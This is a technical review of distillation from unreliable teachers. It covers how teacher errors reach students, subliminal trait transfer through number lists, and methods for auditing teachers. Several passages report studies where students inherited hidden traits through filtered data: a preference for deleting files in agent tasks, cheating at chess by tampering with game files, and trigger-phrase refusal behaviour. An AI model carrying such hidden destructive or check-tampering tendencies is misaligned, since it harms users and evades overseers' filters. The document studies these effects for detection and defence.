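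Training on these scores sometimes lowers the student's accuracy. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B only on problems that it solved at most 75% of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight versions they compared, even though the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. They attribute the drop to the incorrect beginnings of the student's attempts. With the same training program, a weaker student improved from 43.6% to 48.2% on school mathematics. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the main test had only 30 problems and three repeats of one version changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points.

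Incorrect prefixes can't fully explain the results. In Yang, Tang and colleagues' experiment, the problems that both teachers failed must have been hard for the student too, yet it gained 13.7 points. That student began at 13% with its thinking mode off. The other student, which got worse, already solved 40–47% of AIME 2024 problems, so it probably had less to gain from a better way of reasoning, and the misleading scores may have affected it more.

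### Teachers that can finish a task but reward delay

The clearest case of a teacher that can do a task but scores attempts at it badly comes from agents. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, Zhao and Yu (2026) let a nine-billion-parameter teacher take over from a four-billion-parameter student at the points where the two disagreed most. The teacher's success rate was modestly higher than the student's from the same points on household tasks (44.2% against 39.9%), online shopping (10.2% against 6.1%) and simulated science experiments (27.5% against 18.6%). This suggests that drift had not carried the student beyond the teacher's abilities.

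The teacher's scores did not pass this ability on. Students trained on those scores used up all their turns in about a third of the household and science tasks and more than half of the shopping tasks. Zhao and Yu explain that the teacher scores each token without seeing how the attempt ends. Another search or look around is reasonable at almost any single moment, so the teacher scores it well, even though a long series of them uses up the turns. When Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful completions, the probability it gave to the student's words of hesitation and searching fell by 6–17%, compared with 4–5% for the rest of the student's reasoning.

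They then trained a copy of the teacher to give these better-informed scores without seeing the completion. With the new scores, students ran out of turns about half as often, and the four-billion-parameter student's success on household tasks rose from 65.8% to 81.9%.

In both cases the student trained on its own attempts, so drift could not have caused the difference. Scoring those attempts corrects the mismatch between training and use, at least while the stored text still resembles what the student writes. It does not correct the teacher's preferences, so if the teacher favours another search when the student should finish, the student learns to keep searching.

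## Can a teacher pass on faults that do not show in its data?

A teacher can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on the lists then named the owl as its favourite animal more often. A developer can, at least in principle, find wrong answers or faulty actions by reading the stored data, but these lists contain nothing that a reader would think to remove.

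### The number experiment

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats the experiment with open models. Each teacher was a model given a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You love owls". The teacher continued 30,000 lists of numbers. The researchers filtered out malformed lists and kept 10,000 of the rest. The student was the same model without the instruction. Because training on numbers can itself change what a model says about animals, they also trained a control student on lists from a teacher with no instruction.

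The size of the effect varied widely between models and traits. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, while the student whose teacher had been told to love him did so in about 78%. But students of teachers told to love elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. When the teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers, the effect was generally weaker but did not disappear.

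Given one list from a teacher with a trait and one from the control teacher, a simple classifier would tell which was which about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The signal can still add up over thousands of lists. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) built artificial lists by drawing each number at random, using the frequencies with which a biased teacher chose its first number. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in very small models from the Pythia family. They produced only 5–36% in four OLMo models, so most of the signal in those models must have depended on something else, such as the order of the numbers.

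### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters, $\theta_0$. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. On any training prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

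$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, regardless of the prompt's topic. If the teacher gained its trait from one small gradient step, $\Delta$ is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest. The student's step then strengthens the trait too, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the training outputs.

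Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0, and its liking for owls is $3a + 4b$. A gradient step moves the teacher to $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, which raises its liking for owls to 25. The numbers the teacher writes depend only on $a$. A student that learns to match those numbers moves $a$ to 3 and leaves $b$ at 0, so its liking for owls rises to 9. In a model with different starting parameters, the numbers might depend on a parameter that does not affect its liking for owls.

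*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the direction of the first training step, and real training takes many steps. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a teacher that has only been given an instruction, because its parameters have not changed.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. They found that an instruction to love cats acts largely like such a vector, and that training on the teacher's lists creates a similar vector in the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, almost none of the trait reached the student. For four of 16 animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector directly to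 the model did not make it prefer the animal. As the theory predicted, none of these four preferences passed to a student.

### Does the student need the same base model?

A steering vector affects a model's numbers in ways that are specific to that model, so a student built on another model should learn little from them. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a skill when they trained a Nemotron model on general answers from a Qwen model that had become very good at counting letters. The student counted correctly 9.5% of the time, and its control 9.3%.

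Tang and colleagues found that transfer can occur without a shared base model, but it is much rarer and weaker. They compared each student's probability of naming the teacher's animal with the highest probability that any control student reached. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of training runs exceeded that control maximum, and the median gain among those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of runs exceeded it, with a median gain of 0.8 points. That is still far more runs than chance would produce.

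### Is the effect an artefact of the training method?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original model's weights fixed and learns a correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, whose width is called the rank. In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends heavily on the rank. They trained Qwen students on lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves, then measured how often the students named the wolf. A model without this training did so 8.9% of the time.

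| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming the wolf | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The best rank differed between animals (8 for cats and 64 for eagles), which may explain why earlier tests at a single rank missed some traits. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models.

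Tang and colleagues found the effect with full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so it does not always require LoRA. Even an effect limited to LoRA would matter in practice, because developers use LoRA widely.

Nief and colleagues also object that the trait often appears only when the prompt resembles the one used in training. The students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers tested the rank-32 student without that prompt, its rate of showing the trait fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The trait may therefore never appear in normal use, but a developer who tests the student with a different system prompt from the one used in training could also miss it.

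### Agents that prefer to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis extended the experiment to agents in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (April 2026). They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right action. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that referred to a destructive action and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

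In the first test, the student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or take a milder step such as archiving it. The control students' teachers were trained either on random harmless tasks or on the same 150 tasks with a reversible action in place of each destructive one. In a second test, the agents worked for up to eight turns in a simulated environment and could investigate before acting.

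| Model | Destructive first choice, one turn | Destructive first choice, several turns | Attempts ending in destruction, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The control students had also learned to write short plans that commit to an action at once, which made them more likely to choose a destructive one, so the teacher's bias explains only part of the one-turn effect. When the students could investigate first, the controls chose destructive actions almost as rarely as the untrained model, but the biased teacher's student still chose them about five times as often as the controls. These averages are rough, because the three training runs that average 35.5% gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

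The cleaning may itself have passed on information. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but less than 1% of the control teachers' plans, so the biased teacher's student saw a different mix of tasks. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters the cleaning removed few plans, but the students still became more destructive. Dang and colleagues also had another language model check each remaining plan for destructive intent. This check removed one plan in 1,200, and the effect did not shrink.

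The students still almost always complied when a task explicitly forbade destruction, but their default behavior changed for tasks that left the choice open.

Dubiński and colleagues report a similar result. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that a model can win only by tampering with the game's files. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

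### Shifts after ordinary distillation

Few developers train on number lists, but a student's behaviour can also shift when it learns from a teacher's correct answers to ordinary questions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios to make two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept a risk of harm to people in order to reach a goal and one less willing. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers and used them to train students with different base models.

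The test scenarios required an agent to choose between its goal and avoiding harm. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 58.7% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. The teachers' own rates were 56.3% and 24.9%, so the student reproduced most of the difference. For a Granite student, the rates were 51.5% and 28.1%. Two Mistral teachers were made in the same way, but their students differed less, and in one case hardly at all.

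Outcome filtering does not help here, because every answer is already correct. Much of the gap came from about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving these tokens out of the loss cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for the Qwen student and from 23.5 to 9.5 for the Granite student. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not reduce it consistently. Many of the 2% were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". On-policy distillation from the same teachers also produced a gap, of 7 to 9 points.

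These results don't fully fit the theory of a shared starting point, because the students had different base models from their teachers. Full sentences can carry information that any model can learn from, such as a cautious way of reasoning, so this may be a different effect from the one found with numbers.

### What a developer can find by reading the data

A developer who reads the teacher's stored outputs can find a wrong answer, an invalid tool call or a plan that deletes a file, but will not find a preference carried by how often certain numbers appear or by the choice between ordinary words. In some cases, the data cannot show the trait at all. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a teacher that becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on, and reports that students acquired this habit from single exchanges, which are too short to show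 it.

Automatic tools may eventually find some of these traits before training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers must use the model itself to locate the patterns because people cannot see them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a tool meant to describe the effect in words. For now, the more direct way to find such a trait is to test the trained student and compare it with a control.

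The test also has to cover more than the teacher's own trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on data from a teacher with one preference changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 related answers. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more, in relative terms, than the teacher's preferred answer. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". A developer who asked only about emerald could underestimate how much the student had changed.

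### Do errors of competence pass in the same way?

Most of this evidence concerns preferences. To test a skill, Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in a text and had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised a student's counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%. When the researchers applied LoRA only to the attention layers of both models, the student reached 59.8%.

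A completely new skill was harder to pass on. The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text learned to answer in the right format, with four whole numbers, but predicted them no better than always guessing the average. When a student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for similar text, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher.

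Knowledge of test questions may also pass through number lists, though the evidence is weaker. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, fine-tuned teachers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Four students trained on the teachers' number lists scored 3.2 points higher on average than before. But the researchers ran a control for only one student. Its score rose by 3.5 points with lists from the fine-tuned teacher and by 2.0 points with lists from a teacher that had not been trained on the questions, a difference of about three questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the same student scored 56.3% with the trained teacher and 47.4% with the control teacher. Two Gemma students hardly changed on that test, and most results come from a single training run.

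In both papers, teachers passed on correct skills or answers, so the evidence that they can pass on mistakes is indirect. The theoretical argument applies to wrong behaviour as well as right, and a teacher that counts letters badly could presumably make its student worse at counting. But many systematic errors, such as failing to convert minutes into hours in speed problems, appear only under certain conditions, and conditional behaviour passes poorly through unrelated text. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger phrase, and the teachers did so at least 98.5% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' text refused no more often than untrained models, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused in up to 85.5% of cases. Dubiński and colleagues passed on a conditional habit through text alone, but only partly, and they needed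 4.5 million number lists.

If errors behave like these skills and habits, training on unrelated text from the teacher is more likely to strengthen a mistake the student already tends to make than to teach it a new one. Training on the teacher's stored probabilities carries a greater risk of both.

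## How can one tell that a teacher is unreliable in a domain?

A teacher can have high overall accuracy and still be unreliable in one domain. Suppose 95% of the prompts are school mathematics, which the teacher gets right 98% of the time, and the rest are pharmacology, which it gets right 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is $0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 94.6\%$, the same as for a teacher that is 94.6% accurate in both subjects. Grading a random sample of its answers may not reveal the problem either, because 200 random prompts include only about ten on pharmacology.

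### Auditing one domain at a time

The most direct test is to grade a sample of the teacher's answers from each domain against clean labels. If a share $a$ of $n$ graded answers is right, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 200 answers and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 6 percentage points. Halving it takes 800 answers. Detecting a serious fault takes far fewer, since a teacher that gets only 6 of 20 pharmacology questions right almost certainly has an accuracy below 60% in that domain.

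The formula fails when the sample contains no errors, because the margin is then zero. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 answers is $(1-e)^{100}$, which is 5% when $e$ is about 3%. A sample of 100 answers can therefore contain no errors even if about 6,000 answers in a store of 200,000 are wrong.

Auditing many domains also produces false alarms. If a teacher is 90% accurate in each of 20 domains and the developer grades 50 answers from each, the lowest score will typically be about 82%. The developer should grade a new sample from the lowest-scoring domain before concluding that the teacher is weak there.

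An audit should grade answers sampled with the same settings as the stored teacher outputs. In *ErrOPD*, the teachers that ended lists early in 19–22% of samples still produced valid lists when they always picked the most probable token, so an audit with that setting would have missed the error.

Clean labels are expensive, so developers also use checks that need none.

### Repeated sampling and confidence

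If a teacher gives conflicting answers to the same factual question, at least one of them is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues detected confabulations using semantic entropy, which is higher when sampled answers, grouped by meaning, are spread over more groups. It is zero when the teacher makes the same mistake every time, so it detects only errors that vary between samples.

A model can give the same false answer every time it is sampled. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that for about 12% of the false answers that Llama 3 8B gave to reading questions, all ten samples were identical.

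Models seem to make more confident errors after developers turn them into assistants. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions in *The Alignment Paradox*. They counted an error as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the tuned versions made 560 to 2,061. In 68.4% of these cases, the tuned model gave the same false answer in all ten further samples.

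They also measured how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, using the standard score, AUC. Here, AUC is the chance that a random wrong answer has higher entropy than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for tuned ones. This drop is surprisingly large, since confident errors were only about a tenth of the tuned models' wrong answers. Even a smaller drop would matter, because most teachers are tuned models.

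Filtering by the teacher's confidence also misses confident errors. When the tuned Qwen3-14B gave an answer a probability of at least 0.95, the answer was wrong 23% of the time, compared with 4% for the base version.

### Agreement between teachers

A developer can also ask a second teacher and trust the answers on which both agree. This fails when they make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

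$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two teachers each accept 10% of false claims, the share that both accept is 1% if their errors are independent, 3.7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and 10% if the correlation is 1.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge claims from five datasets. On the three that tested reading, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, even after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. On simple statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, the figure was below 3%.

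Contradictions reveal some of these shared errors without labels. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is greater than 72, both have made a mistake, whichever statement is true. Suppose two models accept the same false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check then proves that the false-agreement rate is at least 6%. It misses the other four because a model that accepts only the false statement is as consistent as one that accepts only the true one. On the three reading datasets, this check proved that at least 2–11% of the jointly accepted claims were false. Gorbett and colleagues also prove that the models' unlabelled answers alone cannot guarantee a higher minimum.

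Choosing teachers from different developers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture shared substantially more errors. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimated quantities, and their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83 between models. The correlation was 0.64–0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme questions. Models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to judge claims from each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26,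 but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

Adding more teachers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. With an average error correlation of $\phi = 0.391$, the nine votes carry about as much information as

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8\phi} = 2.2$$

independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The reference answers were majority votes among 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings.

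Disagreement between teachers is more informative, because at least one of them must be wrong. In the tests with classifiers, disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate classifier's errors.

### Removing the question

A teacher's signal may reflect habits of wording more than the question. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (August 2026), in *When Teachers Mislead*, test for this in on-policy distillation. For each token of the student's answer, they compute the difference $A_t$ between the student's and the teacher's log-probabilities. They then delete the question, keep the answer so far, and compute the difference again:

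$$\Delta_t = \big|A_t^{\text{with question}} - A_t^{\text{without question}}\big|$$

If $\Delta_t$ is close to zero, the teacher's signal hardly depends on the question. The researchers flag tokens that have both a small $\Delta_t$ and a large $A_t$, since a token has much effect on training only when $A_t$ is large.

About 70% of the flagged tokens in a set of image questions were content words, and most of those had appeared before. The student already predicted many of the flagged tokens with high confidence, so a check based on its uncertainty would miss them. Leaving the flagged tokens out of training raised a student's score on geometry problems from 67.2% to 72.2%, while leaving out a similar number of random tokens raised it only to 67.6%. This suggests that the flagged signals were harmful. The flagged signals almost disappeared early in training in mathematics without images.

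The check tests whether the teacher's signal depends on the question, not whether the signal is correct. It can miss a wrong answer, such as "Sydney" for Australia's capital, because the teacher is still responding to the question and its signal would change if the question were removed. It can also flag a correct token that follows from the answer so far.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

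Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data cannot, in general, show which teacher a student should learn from. In their example, each input consists of three independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are each $+1$ or $-1$. Two teachers give the numerical answers

$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u + z$ from the first teacher and $-2u + z$ from the second. In one world, the true answer is $\tfrac12 u + v$. In the other, it is the exact opposite, $-\tfrac12 u - v$. The average squared errors are:

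| | Truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac12 u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Without labels, the developer sees the same inputs, teacher answers and trained students in both worlds. The developer therefore can't tell which teacher to choose, because the first is better in one world and the second is better in the other. The developer also can't tell whether training helps, because the first teacher's student is less accurate than its teacher in one world and more accurate in the other. Comparing the teachers shows how their errors differ, but not what error they share.

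In this example, one exact label is enough because the two possible truths always have opposite signs. Real problems have more than two possible truths, and labels can be noisy. Li and Cai prove that the added error from weighting the teachers imperfectly shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of clean labels. The number of labels needed depends on the number of unresolved differences between the teachers, which is always smaller than the number of teachers, and not on the size of the student's representation. In a simulation with four unresolved differences and a noise variance of 1, the added error was about 4.3 divided by the number of labels, or 0.04 with 100 labels.

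They also simulated how many labels are needed to decide, for every teacher at once, whether a student would improve on it, with a 10% chance of at least one mistake. When the teachers were in effect duplicates, 100 to 110 labels were enough, regardless of the number of teachers. When the decisions were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for two teachers to 749 for 256.

These results, like Li and Cai's on inherited errors, cover only linear students. Labeling a random sample can also miss rare inputs. If a kind of question makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, which is another reason to sample each domain separately.

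### Trust functions

Labels from one dataset can sometimes help to detect a teacher's errors on another. In *Trust Functions* (June 2026), Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi train a small neural network to predict whether a teacher's answer is correct. The network's input is the teacher's last-layer hidden state at the final token of the answer, which is the list of numbers the teacher uses to compute its next token. The network learns from questions with known answers, then gives each new answer a score between 0 and 1.

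The table shows how well these scores separated right answers from wrong ones, and what share of the highest-scoring answers was correct. The researchers kept those highest-scoring answers for training.

| Task | Teacher | Labels came from | AUC | Kept answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU | 0.92 | 98% |
| Competition mathematics (Omni-MATH) | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 0.83 | 69% |
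| Mathematics (MATH) | Gemma 3 1B | GSM8K | 0.84 | 95% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | other puzzles | 0.91 | 95% |

The multiple-choice figure is an average over five tests with very different results. The AUC was at least 0.997 on three tests, but 0.85 on science questions and 0.76 on questions about social situations. Near-perfect scores are unusual, and the teacher may have seen the public questions from those three tests during its own training. The closer analysis used chess to avoid that kind of problem.

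They then trained students on the highest-scoring answers. For comparison, they trained other students on the same number of randomly chosen teacher answers, answers the teacher gave a high probability, or true labels. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the larger students.

| Task and student | Teacher | Untrained | Random | Confident | Trusted | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
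| Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Knowledge, OLMo 2 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo 2 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The Llama result is the most convincing. Training on randomly selected or confident answers made that student worse, while training on trusted answers improved it almost as much as training on true labels did. The AIME result is weaker evidence because randomly selected answers already gave the Qwen student most of the possible gain. On the knowledge tests, keeping only the answers on which two teachers agreed gave 85.1% for the Qwen student and 76.7% for the OLMo student, both below the trust function's results.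 In chess, selecting answers by the teacher's stated confidence was worse than selecting them at random for four of the five Qwen students.

The Qwen chess student did better with trusted answers than with true labels, partly because many of the supposedly wrong moves were better than the official solutions, according to the chess program Stockfish. But replacing those moves with the official solutions lowered the score only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the trust function selected.

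The method's main weakness is that it depends on the format of the task. A trust function trained on MMLU worked well on other multiple-choice tests, but one trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.556 on those tests, barely better than guessing. Performance can also drop on a new dataset in a similar format. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector of shared errors on two models' activations, and its AUC fell from 0.82 to between 0.64 and 0.66 on datasets outside its training data.

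Trust functions also need many labels. In chess, the AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The developer needs access to the teacher's hidden states, which commercial interfaces do not normally provide.

A developer still has to decide how high a score an answer needs. In the knowledge tests, the researchers set the number of kept answers by counting how many the teacher had got right, which takes true labels for the new data. They also describe a more practical method that uses a small graded sample from the new domain. If a share $r$ of the $n$ graded answers above some threshold is wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate above that threshold is at most

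$$r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The method requires 150 graded answers above the threshold, even if all are right, to give 95% confidence that at most 10% of the kept answers are wrong. Trying several thresholds on the same sample weakens the guarantee. When the researchers tested the method with a 10% limit, it kept 16.1% of the teacher's answers.

### Testing the finished student

Auditing the teacher doesn't show which of its errors the student has learned, so a developer can also test the finished student on questions the teacher got wrong and count how often the student gives the same wrong answer. The developer also needs a control, such as a student trained from the same starting model on clean labels. If the distilled student repeats 60 of 100 teacher errors and the control repeats 25, distillation probably accounts for about 35 of the 60.

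Without the control, the count could be misleading, because many models give some of the same wrong answers even without distillation, as in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so shared correct answers don't make the models look alike. This measure leaves out the teacher's errors that the student avoids, so a developer should count those too.

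For numerical answers, the student's error splits into parts. Let $f$ be the true answer, $t$ the teacher's and $s$ the student's, and let $E$ denote an average over the test inputs. Then

$$E(f-s)^2 = E(f-t)^2 + E(t-s)^2 + 2E(f-t)(t-s)$$

The first two terms are the teacher's error and the imitation gap. Hara and Hino use an identity of this kind to distinguish imitating the teacher well from doing the task well. If the last term is negative, the student's departures from the teacher tend to correct the teacher's mistakes.

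In *ErrOPD*, the researchers knew how often each teacher made the planted error, measured how often the student made it before training, and trained another student with a teacher that did not make it, for comparison. They also fine-tuned students on text the teachers had written, as in ordinary offline distillation. Six students whose teachers ended lists early in 19–22% of samples did the same in about 19–23%, having almost never done so before training.

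A developer's tests of the student can hide such an error. Always picking the most probable token hid it in the Qwen3 students, as it had in their teachers. Scoring only the lists that a program could read was also misleading. In 13 groups that contained both sound and failing versions of a student, the version with the best score on readable lists was a failing one 62% of the time, compared with 30% for a random choice. When unreadable lists were scored as zero, the best-scoring version was never a failing one, though 13 groups are too few for precise rates.

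A developer can compare an agent's whole trajectories with its teacher's, but similarity does not show whether the student copied good or bad habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared 498 attempts at software repair by a 32-billion-parameter student with 284 by its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used all the teacher's types of action but varied them less. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns, compared with 19.3% for its failed attempts.

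## What can be done when the teacher is unreliable?

A developer can reduce some teacher errors without outside information. Averaging several responses per prompt reduces errors that vary between responses, and masking the steps that trigger an error message needs only the environment's output. But if the teacher makes the same mistake every time and nothing visibly fails, correcting it requires outside information. The least demanding source is a yes-or-no check on each stored answer. Other remedies need clean labels, reference solutions or a check that runs throughout training.

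### Outcome filtering

Outcome filtering runs a verifier once on each stored trajectory and discards the failures. Results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that this filtering helps most when the teacher is weak.

A filter that checks only the final answer also keeps right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Suppose the teacher reasons soundly, and so answers correctly, in a share $s$ of its attempts, and its other attempts end in the right answer by luck with probability $g$. The share of unsound trajectories among those that pass is then

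$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

With four answer options, a random guess is correct with probability $g = 0.25$. If the teacher reasons soundly 90% of the time, about 3% of the trajectories that pass are unsound. If it reasons soundly only 20% of the time, half are unsound. When the answer is a number that is hard to guess, with, say, $g = 0.01$, only about 4% of the weaker teacher's passing trajectories are unsound. Multiple-choice questions are therefore a poor basis for filtering in domains where the teacher is weak.

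Filtering also reduces the share of hard problems in the data. Suppose a dataset holds ten attempts at a problem the teacher solves 90% of the time and ten at a problem it solves 10% of the time. Filtering leaves about nine correct attempts at the first and one at the second, so the hard problem's share drops from a half to a tenth. A developer can compensate by sampling hard problems more often and keeping the same number of successes for each problem, but a success takes 10 attempts on average when the teacher's success rate is 10%, and 100 when it is 1%. Rebalancing also adds more answers that are correct by luck, because they make up a larger share of the successes on hard problems.

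The verifier makes mistakes too. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, had language-model judges recheck a sample of mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had marked wrong. Excluding ambiguous cases, the judges found that 16% to 65% of these solutions were correct, depending on the size of the model that wrote them. Reading a few dozen rejected answers is a quick way to find out whether a filter has this problem.

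### Giving doubtful supervision less weight

A teacher that fails a problem may still give useful scores on a student's attempt at it. In September 2026, *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* described a way to keep such scores but reduce their influence.

The store holds one student attempt at each problem, with the teacher's scores for the attempt's tokens. The teacher also writes its own answer to each problem, and a verifier checks that answer. In the main experiment, the teacher, Qwen3-8B, failed 4,830 of 17,398 mathematics problems.

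A copy of the student first trains for 150 updates on only the problems the teacher solved. The researchers then take the stored attempts at the failed problems and compare the probability of each token before and after this training:

$$\ell_t = \log p_{\text{after}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log p_{\text{before}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

If the probability of a token rose from 0.2 to 0.3, $\ell_t$ is 0.41. A high value means that learning from problems the teacher can solve made the student more likely to write that token, which the researchers take as a sign that the attempt is "learnable".

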